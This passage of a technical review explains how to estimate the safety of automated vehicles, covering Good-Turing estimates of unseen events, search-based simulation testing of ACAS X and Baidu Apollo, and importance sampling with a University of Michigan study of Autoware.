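Of the 10,000 events, 120 are each the only one of their type. An event picked at random therefore has a 1.2% chance of differing in type from all the others, and the chance that the next event the fleet meets will be of a new type is about the same.

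The estimate is accurate even though it describes events nobody has seen. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.62/n, where n is the number of events observed, however common or rare the different types are. For 10,000 events, the typical error is at most about 0.8 percentage points.

A developer may also worry about types it has seen too rarely to test properly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to conditions with less data than a chosen minimum. If 80 types appeared exactly twice, the chance that the next event belongs to a type seen only once is about 2 × 80 / 10,000 = 1.6%. Adding the 1.2% for new types gives 2.8% as the share of future events that would belong to types the fleet had seen at most once.

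The estimate depends on how engineers define a type, and it is unhelpful if the types are too narrow or too broad. If they record the colour of every vehicle, almost every event will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. If they use only "vehicle", "person" and "other", no type will appear just once and the estimate will be zero. Engineers should put two events in the same type only if they challenge the car in roughly the same way. For example, an overturned lorry and a parked one should be separate types if the car might recognise only one of them.

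The method also assumes that events are independent and that conditions stay the same. If ten cars from the fleet drive past the same carnival parade, the parade appears ten times in the records, so it no longer counts as a type seen once and the estimate will be too low. The estimate is also of little use in a new city or season. An estimate from the Phoenix suburbs, for example, would not have applied to San Francisco, where Waymo found crowds and scooter riders much more common.

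### The heavy tail

Many developers improve a self-driving car by driving it until it fails, fixing the failure and driving again. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman argues that this may never make a car safe enough, because there may be too many kinds of rare event to fix one at a time. Even if each kind is extremely unlikely, together they can still happen often. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

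Suppose two cars each encounter a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles. The first car faces ten types of surprise, each occurring once per million miles. After 10 million miles it has encountered each type about ten times, and its developer can fix nearly all of them. The second car faces 100,000 types, each occurring once per 10 billion miles. It also encounters about 100 surprises in 10 million miles, but almost all are of different types. Fixing them removes about 100 of the 100,000 types, so the rate of surprises falls by only 0.1%. Halving the rate would take about 7 billion miles. If one surprise in a thousand killed somebody, the second car would still have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles after those 100 fixes.

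Koopman concludes that a car also has to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond safely, for example by slowing down or stopping.

The usual reply is that most crashes come from a few common types of conflict, such as running into the car ahead or turning across oncoming traffic. Some evidence supports this. SHRP2 uses only 95 types to describe the conflicts of human drivers. Liu and colleagues note that most crashes of automated vehicles also happen in ordinary driving. Many of the gaps in Waymo's catalogue involved ordinary events too, such as vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways. One fix can also help with many related events, so the example of 100,000 separate types is too pessimistic.

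This reply is enough for some safety targets but not for others. Suppose common conflicts cause 90% of human drivers' crashes. A car that avoided all of them and was no better than a human in rare situations would have 90% fewer crashes, well above the robotaxi developer's target of 50%. But it could not be 100 times safer than a human driver, because the rare situations would still leave it with 10% as many crashes.

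The car may also drive much worse than people do in rare situations. A human driver who sees a man in a chicken costume knows that he is a pedestrian, but a perception network might not. If the car crashed ten times as often as a human in those situations, it would lose everything it had gained in the common ones. Human crash records can't show how the car handles rare situations, so the developer has to use events from its own cars. Good-Turing estimation can distinguish the two cars in the example, because almost none of the first car's surprises would be of a type seen only once, while nearly all of the second car's would be.

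### When to stop collecting scenarios

The simplest rule is to stop when every bin contains a test. This gives engineers a clear goal and shows them where to test next, but only if the coverage measure behaves properly. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that coverage should never fall when a developer adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests and should have a known maximum. Counting the bins that contain a test meets all three conditions.

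Some neuron coverage measures can fall as tests are added. Kim and colleagues examine one based on the variance of a neuron's outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set tests more. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer couldn't use it to tell when testing was complete. But even a measure without these flaws can only show that the developer has tested everything on its own list.

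Another rule is to stop when new types of event become rare enough, for example when the Good-Turing estimate falls below 0.1%. This rule accounts for events outside the list. A related method, which *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories* attributes to Hauer and colleagues, treats scenarios as balls drawn from an urn and calculates how many draws it takes to see every category. If a category makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, a developer needs about 30,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It needs about 76,000 for the same chance of seeing all of 100 such categories. However, the developer has to assume how rare the rarest category is, since it cannot measure the frequency of a category it has never seen.

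Neither calculation considers how dangerous the missing events are. A new type of event might be a plastic bag blowing across the road or a child lying in it. The developer could therefore set a limit on the remaining risk:

crash rate from new types = rate of new types × chance of a crash when the car meets one

Suppose the 10,000 events came from a million miles of driving, or one per 100 miles. If 1.2% of events are of new types, the car meets one about every 8,300 miles. The best available evidence of how it will handle them is its record on the 120 types it met only once. If it handled all 120 without a crash, the zero-failure formula gives an upper confidence bound of 3 / 120 = 2.5% on the chance of a crash. New types alone could therefore cause a crash as often as every 330,000 miles. The robotaxi developer's target was one police-reported crash every 600,000 miles from all causes,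 so the developer should keep collecting data.

If the fleet drives 10 million miles and records 100,000 events, and there are still only 120 types it has seen exactly once, it meets a new type about every 83,000 miles. With another clean record, the bound becomes one crash every 3.3 million miles, which uses 18% of the crash target. A developer that had allowed 20% for unknown events could then stop testing.

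The calculation is rough because it treats 1.2% as exact and assumes that unseen types are no harder than those seen once. They may well be harder, since they are rarer. The calculation also cannot show whether the fleet meets the target for fatal crashes, which was one per 118 million miles. For new types to cause no more than a fifth of the fatal crashes this target allows, fewer than one in 7,000 encounters with them could be fatal, even after the 10 million miles. The fleet would have seen only 120 types exactly once, far too few to show whether the rate is that low.

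## Searching simulation for failures

A search program uses the result of each simulated run to choose the next one, moving towards failures, instead of fixing its tests in advance as a catalogue does. Suppose again that a car crashes in one out of ten million cut-ins. A simulator drawing cut-ins at random from real traffic would need about ten million runs to produce one crash. But if all the crashes happen at short gaps on wet roads, a program that moves towards shorter gaps and wetter roads can find them in far fewer runs.

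### Scoring a near miss

The tester first defines a failure, such as contact with another vehicle. Most runs end without one, so the tester also needs a score for how close each run came to failing. A common choice is the minimum time to collision during the run.

In the cut-in example, the automated car travels at 100 km/h and the other car at 60 km/h. If the automated car brakes exactly as the EU rule assumes, the scores are:

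| Gap at the cut-in | Minimum time to collision |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 3.4 seconds |
| 20 m | 1.5 seconds |
| 15 m | 0.8 seconds |
| 13 m | Crash |

The first three rows would all get the same pass/fail verdict, but the score shows that shorter gaps bring the car closer to a crash. The program simulates a few cases, scores them, creates new cases similar to those with the lowest scores, and repeats until it has used its allotted runs. It saves every failure so that engineers can replay it.

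The last row also shows how a search can go wrong. A gap of 13 metres leaves 1.17 seconds, just under the 1.18-second threshold, so the EU rule no longer requires the car to avoid the crash. Unless the definition of failure excludes such crashes, the program will collect many of them.

### Choosing the next case

Random search draws every case independently. An evolutionary search, such as a genetic algorithm, keeps the cases with the best scores, mixes their parameters and makes small random changes. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict the score of each untested case and the uncertainty of that prediction. The program next runs a case that looks dangerous or whose score is highly uncertain. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to control the other road users, with a reward for causing a failure. Unlike a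 fixed script, this program can respond to the tested car during the run.

| Method | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | No preparation, and all runs can happen at once | Failures that need a rare combination of values |
| Evolutionary search | Often thousands of runs, and each generation must wait for the previous one | Failures far from its best early cases |
| Bayesian optimisation | Few runs, but extra computation between them | Failures that depend on many parameters or on abrupt changes in behaviour |
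| Reinforcement learning | Often thousands of training runs, and a reward that takes skill to design | Failures unlike those it has learned to cause |

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of searching for crashes, using two small driving programs in a simple two-dimensional simulator. Each method had 4,000 tests, and a crash counted only if the tested car should have avoided it. Genetic search found more of these crashes than random search did, and more than reinforcement learning that was rewarded for any crash. When the reward favoured avoidable crashes, reinforcement learning found more than genetic search. The best method used reinforcement learning to find dangerous manoeuvres, then genetic search to replay them from different starting positions and speeds. It found 60% to 70% more avoidable crashes than reinforcement learning alone.

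Such results may not carry over to other systems. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated a study in which reinforcement learning had beaten random testing, but did not confirm the result. A redesigned learning program did beat random testing.

When each simulation is slow, testers can train a fast model, called a surrogate, to predict which cases will fail, then simulate only the cases it rates most likely to fail. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each method 50 simulated tests. For a program that parks a car, random testing found an average of 0.5 new failures and the best surrogate found 14.5. Kriging, a type of model often used in Bayesian optimisation, found at most 2.8. The parking tests had 24 parameters, which is a lot for such a model. However, *DreamTest* fitted the Kriging model once to old records instead of updating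 it after every run, so the comparison did not fully test Bayesian optimisation.

A fair comparison should also include the resources needed to prepare the tests. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that many search methods assume the simulator takes few resources to run and don't count the resources used in preparation.

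### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into it at the last moment, so a search for any failure can produce cases too unlikely to matter. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system designed to replace the existing one, TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

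The method treats a simulated encounter as a sequence of decisions by an adversary, a program that controls the chance events. At each time step t, the simulation is in a state sₜ, which includes the positions and speeds of the aircraft. The adversary chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a turn by one of the pilots, and a statistical model gives the probability of that disturbance, p(xₜ | sₜ). The simulator then calculates the next state, including the effect of any instruction from ACAS X. Among all the paths that end in a failure, the adversary looks for the one with the largest value of

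p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

It learns to do this from a reward with three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is a larger penalty for a less likely disturbance.
- If the encounter ends without a failure, it loses d, the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.
- If the encounter ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. If the bonus is large enough, the adversary therefore looks for a failure first and then for a more likely way to reach one. For example, one path to a collision might need five mild manoeuvres, each with a probability of one in ten, while another needs a single violent manoeuvre with a probability of one in 100 million. The logarithms add up to −11.5 for the first path and −18.4 for the second, so the first path gives a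 higher reward.

The researchers received ACAS X as a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so their adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, which determined the disturbances. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, the adversary could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

It chose the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. At each branching point, the algorithm follows the seed with the highest value of

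Q + c√(ln N / n)

Q is the average reward that has followed from that seed, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed there, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds that the algorithm has rarely tried. The algorithm also adds new seeds gradually. With the settings in this experiment, it would have about 25 seeds at a point it had visited 100 times. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and updates the averages along the path.

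### Results for ACAS X

Each encounter lasted up to 50 one-second steps. For encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions came from an aviation encounter model based on radar data. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, the first after five seconds and later ones after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

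Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found near-collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random simulation found none. In several of the near-collisions, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilots' five-second delay. In one, the pilot who had been told to climb was by then below the other aircraft and climbed towards it.

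For encounters between three aircraft, the researchers instead spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle, heading for its centre, and chose their speeds and altitudes at random within set ranges. The searches found near-collisions in 25 of 100 such encounters. In one, ACAS X gave all three aircraft the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. It did so because it coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. Under the statistical model, this encounter had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for one in which an aircraft had others closing in from above and below. Engineers can use these densities to help decide which problem to fix first, although they are not probabilities. The ACAS X developers already knew about the coordination problem and were working on it.

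The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds, rewarding the adversary when one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. A car developer could use the same method after a software update to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one does not.

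### A search of Baidu Apollo

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software in Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It analysed the code to find how the planner moves between situations, such as from following a lane to stopping at a junction. It then combined 30 of these transitions with different movements by one other car to create 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm varied the other car's position, movement and speed, favouring runs that scored high on a measure of how close the cars were and how poorly Apollo kept to its lane.

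In 20,635 tests, SafePlanner found 520 hazardous behaviours. These fell into 156 cases and were traced to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. At least 407 of the 520 were failures other than collisions, in which the car got stuck, failed to reach its destination or did not carry out an emergency manoeuvre.

One root cause was that the planner allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were at most 3.8 metres apart. In one test they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car could not change lanes and failed to reach its destination. In another failure, the car detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres ahead and could have stopped in about 6.5 metres, but software that smooths the ride prevented it from braking fully, and it crashed. Patching four of the 15 root causes eliminated those problems without apparent side effects.

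The researchers also ran SafePlanner and simpler methods for nine hours each. SafePlanner found ten distinct bugs, while random testing found four and none after the third hour. Removing either the scenario generation or the genetic algorithm reduced SafePlanner's total to seven. The comparison is useful because it counts distinct bugs, but the researchers do not report repeating it, so chance could explain some of the differences. The tests included only one other car, travelling in the same direction, so they could not show how Apollo handles pedestrians or oncoming traffic.

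### How a search can mislead

A search can report the same failure many times, because it concentrates on cases similar to those that have already failed. Humeniuk and colleagues found about 200 different failures in each driving program, but grouping them by the sequence of events left only about 12 patterns. Old records can also inflate the total. Xu and colleagues had records of 132 failures from the parking program's training, but at least 71 did not recur when they tested the final version. A developer should therefore rerun old failures after every update and count root causes instead of failed runs.

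Many crashes in a search may be unavoidable, or may depend on other drivers behaving in ways that no real driver would. Testers can filter these out, but the filter can remove real failures too. Humeniuk and colleagues excluded a crash if the other car had cut in closer than

(v₁² − v₂²) / 2a + v₁τ + 5 metres

where v₁ is the speed of the tested car, v₂ is the speed of the other car, a is their braking (5 m/s²) and τ is a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. At 100 and 60 km/h, the limit is about 60 metres. The filter would therefore excuse a crash after a 20-metre cut-in, although the EU rule requires the car to avoid it. The formula is more lenient mainly because it leaves room for the other car to brake to a stop.

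Simulators also introduce false failures, which can be hard to recognise without checking whether they occur in a different simulator or on a track. In some of the ACAS X encounters, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Real pilots would usually have received a warning about nearby traffic first, but the simulator did not include those warnings. Lee and colleagues concluded that such encounters were even rarer than their model predicted.

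The score can also lead the search away from other failures. If minimum time to collision uses only the gap ahead, it gives no warning when a car drifts into another beside it at the same speed, because that gap is not closing. SafePlanner's score uses the average distance to the other car, so a brief near miss may barely affect it. In adaptive stress testing, once the adversary finds a failure, it uses its remaining runs to look for a more likely one, even if a less likely failure would reveal a different fault. Testers can reduce these problems by using several scores and starting points and reserving some runs for random tests.

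### Why a search cannot give a failure rate

The search counted an encounter if even one of 2,000 attempts to cause a near-collision succeeded, so the 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters do not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time. A later version had a near-collision in 0.017% of about six million simulated encounters from the same encounter model, roughly a thousandth of the search figure. The versions differ, but the search's counting method is the main reason for the gap.

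The number of failures found also depends on how good the search is. Random testing found four bugs in Apollo, and SafePlanner found ten in the same software. A car with more bugs also doesn't necessarily crash more often. A car with a single fault that causes one crash per million cut-ins crashes about 67 times as often as a car with 15 faults that each cause one crash per billion.

Adaptive stress testing takes likelihood into account by searching for the most likely path to a failure, but finding that path does not give the failure rate. The failure rate is the combined probability of every path to a failure, and thousands of slightly less likely paths could together contribute more to it than the most likely one.

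A search that finds no failures is also inconclusive. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 encounters contained no possible near-collision or the search had missed it. If a tester drew 20,000 cut-ins at random from real traffic and saw no crashes, the zero-failure formula would give an upper confidence bound of one crash per 6,700 cut-ins. A search that ran 20,000 cut-ins without a crash would not support that bound, because it did not choose them at the frequencies found in real traffic.

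When a search finds no failures, testers can plant known faults in the software and check whether the search finds them. This measures how well the search detects faults of that kind, but the failure rate also depends on how often dangerous situations occur. Importance sampling uses those frequencies to weight the results of deliberately dangerous tests.

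## Estimating the crash rate from simulation

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to let the car drive in a naturalistic traffic model, where other road users behave with the frequencies observed in real traffic, and count the crashes. If the car crashes in k of n trips, the estimate is k / n. When crashes are rare, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 1/√k of the estimate, so an error of 10% takes 100 crashes. If the chance of a crash is one in a million per trip, the developer needs

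100 / 0.000001 = 100 million trips

At ten minutes per trip, a thousand simulators would take almost two years to run about 100 million trips. Estimating the crash rate of a car ten times safer would take ten times as many trips.

### Running dangerous trips more often

Importance sampling reduces this cost by making dangerous trips more common in the test than on the road, then correcting for the change. Let x be everything that happens around the car during a trip, p(x) the probability of that trip in real traffic, and f(x) the chance that the car crashes on it. The chance of a crash per trip is

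P = Σ p(x) f(x)

The tester draws trips from a different distribution, q(x), which favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The ratio p(x) / q(x) is the trip's weight. The tester adds up the weights of the trips that ended in a crash and divides by the total number of test trips. If the test makes a trip 1,000 times more common than in reality, a crash on that trip counts as a thousandth of a crash.

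On average, the weighted estimate gives the same answer as plain simulation, as long as q(x) is above zero for every trip on which the car could crash. If the test never includes a lorry, the estimate leaves out crashes with lorries, whatever weights are used.

Suppose a certain kind of cut-in occurs in one of 10,000 real trips. The tester runs 2,000 trips and puts the cut-in in half of them, so each trip with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The car crashes in 30 of those 1,000 trips and in none of the others. The estimate is

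30 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.000003

or 3 crashes per million trips, with a standard error of about 18%. Plain simulation would need about 10 million trips to produce 30 crashes.

The estimate is proportional to how often the cut-in occurs. If it occurs in three of 10,000 trips, the true rate is 9 per million and the estimate is three times too low. Running more tests would reduce the 18% error but would not correct this error, because the frequency comes from traffic data. Measuring the frequency to within 10% would take about 100 recorded cut-ins, or about a million recorded trips.

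The test also provides little information about other kinds of crash. If 1,000 ordinary trips produce no crashes, the chance of crashing on such a trip is probably below 3 in 1,000 by the zero-failure formula, but that limit is 1,000 times the estimate of 3 per million. The estimate is therefore useful as the rate of crashes caused by this cut-in, and the developer needs similar tests for other dangers.

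### Splitting

Splitting methods copy simulated trips that are becoming dangerous, while keeping other road users' behaviour at its natural frequencies. Suppose one trip in 100 reaches a time to collision below three seconds, one in 100 of those falls below one second, and one in 100 of those ends in a crash. Multiplying the three fractions gives a crash chance of one in a million per trip.

If a tester runs 10,000 trips, about 100 will reach the three-second level. The simulator saves the state of each trip at that moment and restarts it 100 times with different random events, which makes 10,000 new runs. Doing the same at the one-second level produces about 100 crashes from 30,000 runs in total. These runs contain less information than 30,000 independent ones because many share the same beginning.

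Splitting works only if the simulator can save and restore everything, including the internal state of the car's software. Splitting also needs danger to build up gradually. If the car suddenly swerves into a vehicle beside it, there is no intermediate stage between safe driving and the crash to copy.

### The curse of rarity

A tester can insert one cut-in by hand, but in a city simulation with dozens of road users, a program has to choose which of them should do something dangerous and when. A neural network could learn to make these choices, though almost all of its training data is uneventful driving.

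*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the problem that arises when dangerous events are very rare and the number of variables is huge. A neural network learns by averaging the changes calculated from many examples. If only one example in 1,000 is relevant to crashes, the other 999 mostly add noise. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that the variance of this average is at least 1,000 times what it would be if the network ignored the irrelevant examples. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because dangerous events become even rarer.

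*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) offers a way around this problem. The method removes the uncritical moments from each simulated trip, joins the critical ones together and trains the network only on those. The network sets the probability that a selected vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre at a critical moment. All other vehicles drive naturally.

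The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Plain simulation has to produce about 30 crashes to reach this precision.

| Test | Plain simulation | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane motorway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km of three-lane motorway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
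| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Motorway test track, real car and simulated traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car and simulated traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The best evidence is for the two-lane motorway, where they also ran 234 million plain simulations. The tested car crashed in about one in 6 million of those, and in one in 310 tests with the trained traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the tests. The much larger reductions on the tracks were not checked this way, since nobody could drive 25 million test runs with a real car. The comparison counts only tests, not the computing time needed to train the traffic.

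The simulated world contained only roads and vehicles, so the crash rate estimated from it does not include crashes caused by fog or by a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

### The Michigan study

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published results from applying their two-part assessment to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The operating domain was city driving at up to 30 mph, in daylight and without rain. In the simulations, the software received the exact positions of all other road users, so the results leave out perception mistakes.

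The competency test covered 14 driving skills with 783 cases, each run three times. A single collision meant failing that skill. The skills cover types of crash that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021.

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a cut-in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting in from the next lane | 36 | 0% | Pass |
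| Respond to an oncoming vehicle drifting across | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 55.6% | Fail |
| Turn left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 2.8% | Fail |
| Turn right | 37 | 32.4% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crossing | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Merge into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail |
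| Respond to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | Fail |
| Respond to a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Obey a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |

Autoware passed six of the 14, mostly by driving very cautiously. When following another vehicle at a steady speed, it typically left a gap of 8.5 seconds. But the researchers classed about half of its responses to vehicles drifting in from the next lane as aggressive, though none ended in a collision.

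The researchers then estimated the crash rate by having Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The track has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Vehicles around Autoware sometimes made dangerous manoeuvres, and the researchers weighted the resulting crashes. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Michigan's human drivers had 3.00 per million miles, about a thousandth of that rate.

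The human crash rate comes from crash records, while the simulation also counts impacts below 5 mph, many of which people would not report. The earlier national figure of about 7 vehicles in crashes per million miles includes unreported crashes. Using it would reduce the ratio from about 1,000 to about 430, but Autoware would still be far too dangerous to release.

The laps also exposed faults that the competency test had not been designed to find. When a vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

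A crash rate this high is an easy test for the method. Plain simulation could estimate it to within 10% in about 33,000 miles, compared with 33 million for a car as safe as a human driver. The study therefore provides little evidence that the method can measure the crash rate of a car that is nearly ready for release.

Feng and colleagues had also tested Autoware at Mcity. Their figure of 21 million plain simulations implies about one crash per 700,000 tests, a rate far below one every 332 miles. The version of Autoware and the traffic model had changed by the later study, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a gap this large suggests that an estimated crash rate should be considered together with the set-up that produced it.

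The track tests were much smaller. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy car turning left in front of it in five cases and a dummy child crossing the road in five others, and it passed all ten. Even if these had been a random sample of such cases, ten passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%. The researchers also drove several laps in a real car running Autoware, surrounded by simulated vehicles, and again bypassed its perception. Several kinds of crash occurred, as in the simulation. In one, Autoware braked for a car running a red light but still hit it. Liu and colleagues present these tests as showing that the procedure works on a track and do not estimate a crash rate from them.

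### Does a passed case vouch for its neighbours?

The competency test relies on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In their account of the method, Liu and colleagues surround each passed case with a neighbourhood of radius

γ = 1 / δ

where δ is the risk of the case. An easy case therefore vouches for a wide range of situations and a hard one for a narrow range. The researchers choose enough cases to reach a stated level of confidence, such as 95%, that the car has the skill.

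That confidence depends on an assumption that the tests do not check. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability that a passed case has no hidden failure around it to 1. The calculation then shows how well the neighbourhoods fill the space of possible cut-ins, but not whether they are free of failures.

Some of the study's results count against the assumption. In all six runs of two low-risk roundabout cases, Autoware went ahead of a merging vehicle and then braked, and the vehicle hit it from behind. A risk measure based on how hard the car must brake or accelerate would not identify these cases as dangerous. Failures can also occupy a small part of the space. When turning left across traffic, Autoware crashed in only 7 of 273 runs, so a smaller set of cases could easily have missed the problem.

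In an earlier version of the study, published in 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that Autoware passed all 53 cases of turning left across traffic and all 40 of merging into a roundabout. In the 2026 version it failed both skills. It also passed all 36 cut-in cases in 2026, after failing 14 of 46 in 2025. Either the software was the same, and passing 53 left turns did not show that it could handle similar ones, or the software had changed, and the earlier passes no longer applied. Both versions report the same crash rate and number of laps, so the 2026 competency results may describe different software from the crash rate published with them.

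The successful cut-in tests also included few of the hardest cases. High-risk cut-ins were designed to require braking of at least 4.41 m/s². In the runs, Autoware braked at an average of about 2 m/s², and by the researchers' measure only two runs required more than that. Autoware avoided a collision in both, but two runs are too few to show that it can handle hard cut-ins in general.

A developer can test the assumption by running extra cases chosen at random from the neighbourhoods of passed ones. If 300 such cases produce no failures, the zero-failure formula gives an upper confidence bound of 1% on the failure rate in those neighbourhoods.

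### What a matching crash rate proves

The estimated crash rate also depends on the traffic model. To make simulated drivers crash as real drivers do, Liu and colleagues gave each a small chance of briefly failing to notice one of the six nearest road users. They then adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crash types was close to the one in real records. They reran the simulation after each round of adjustments, which could at most double or halve a probability.

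The finished model produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. It also roughly matched the mix of crash types and locations in Ann Arbor. Liu and colleagues regard this as confirmation that the model is realistic. The comparison is a useful check, since a model in which people crashed ten times too often would clearly be wrong. But they had tuned the model to crash statistics, so the match is weaker evidence than correctly predicting data they had not used.

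Even a perfect match could hide a large error, because a crash rate combines how often people create danger with how well others escape it. Consider two traffic models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins | One per 1,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| Share in which a human driver crashes | 0.3% | 3% |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 |
| Crashes per million miles for a car that crashes in half of them | 500 | 50 |

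Both models match the human crash rate exactly, but their crash rates for the automated car differ by a factor of ten. To tell which is right, the developer has to compare the number of dangerous cut-ins and near misses in each model with the number in real recordings. Liu and colleagues show the range of speeds, traffic densities and waiting times that their model produces, but had no real data to compare them with.

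People may also behave differently around an automated car. Other drivers are more likely to cut in front of a car that leaves an 8.5-second gap, and a car that stops for no visible reason may surprise the driver behind it. Records of human driving contain few examples of either situation.

These doubts hardly matter for Autoware. Even if the model overestimated Autoware's crash rate by a factor of ten, the car would still crash 100 times as often as people do. But for the robotaxi developer whose target is half the human rate, an error of a factor of two could change the decision to release the car.

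### When the weights become unstable

Importance sampling can also give a wrong answer when the traffic model is right. The variance of one test trip's contribution to the estimate is

Σ q(x) w(x)² f(x) − P²

where w(x) is the trip's weight. Because the weights are squared, a few crashes with large weights can contribute most of the random error.

In the cut-in example, each of the 30 crashes had a weight of 0.0002. A trip without the cut-in has a weight of about 2, because such trips are half as common in the test as in real driving. If the car had crashed on one of these trips, the estimate would have jumped from 3 per million trips to about 1,000 per million. Before that crash, the estimate would have looked steady and its calculated error would have been small.

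Changing many decisions in the same trip makes the problem worse, because their weights multiply. Suppose the test raises the chance of a dangerous action from 10% to 50% at ten moments. A trip with no dangerous actions has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or 357, while a trip with ten has a weight of 0.2¹⁰, or about one ten-millionth. Liu and Feng warn that this variance can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenarios. Feng and colleagues limit the variance by changing the behaviour of selected vehicles only at critical moments, since every decision left at its natural frequency has a weight of 1.

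The estimate may be unreliable if it stays low for a long time and then jumps, or if separate batches of tests disagree by more than their calculated errors allow. Testers can also check the average weight of all the test trips, including those without a crash, which should be close to 1. If it is far below 1, the sample has probably missed some trips with large weights.

Another check is the effective number of crashes:

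(sum of the crash weights)² / (sum of their squares)

The effective sample size of 30 crashes with equal weights is 30. Adding one crash with a weight of 2, when the other weights are much smaller, reduces it to about 1 because that crash accounts for nearly the whole estimate. A developer in this position should run more ordinary trips before relying on the result.

These checks can miss a kind of crash that has not yet appeared in the sample. The Michigan method has this weakness because it uses a model of human driving to judge which manoeuvres are likely to cause a crash. The test may rarely create situations that a person would handle easily but the automated car would not.

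Feng and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained the traffic on trips generated by the network they were still training. The finished test underestimated the car's crash rate, although the increasingly frequent crashes during training had looked like progress. They could recognise the error because they had plain simulation results for comparison.

If a car crashes too rarely for plain simulation to measure its crash rate, the developer can compare importance sampling with plain simulation on a deliberately worsened version, such as one that brakes a second late. If the two estimates disagree for the worse car, the developer should not trust the importance sampling estimate for the original car. Agreement is more reassuring across several different faults, because late braking mostly produces crashes that a model of human driving would already predict.

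## Checking that the simulator can be believed

Importance sampling and plain simulation can give the same crash rate and both be wrong. If simulated tyres grip better than real ones, simulated cars stop too soon and both methods underestimate the crash rate. To find such an error, a developer has to compare the simulator with real vehicles, sensors and road users.

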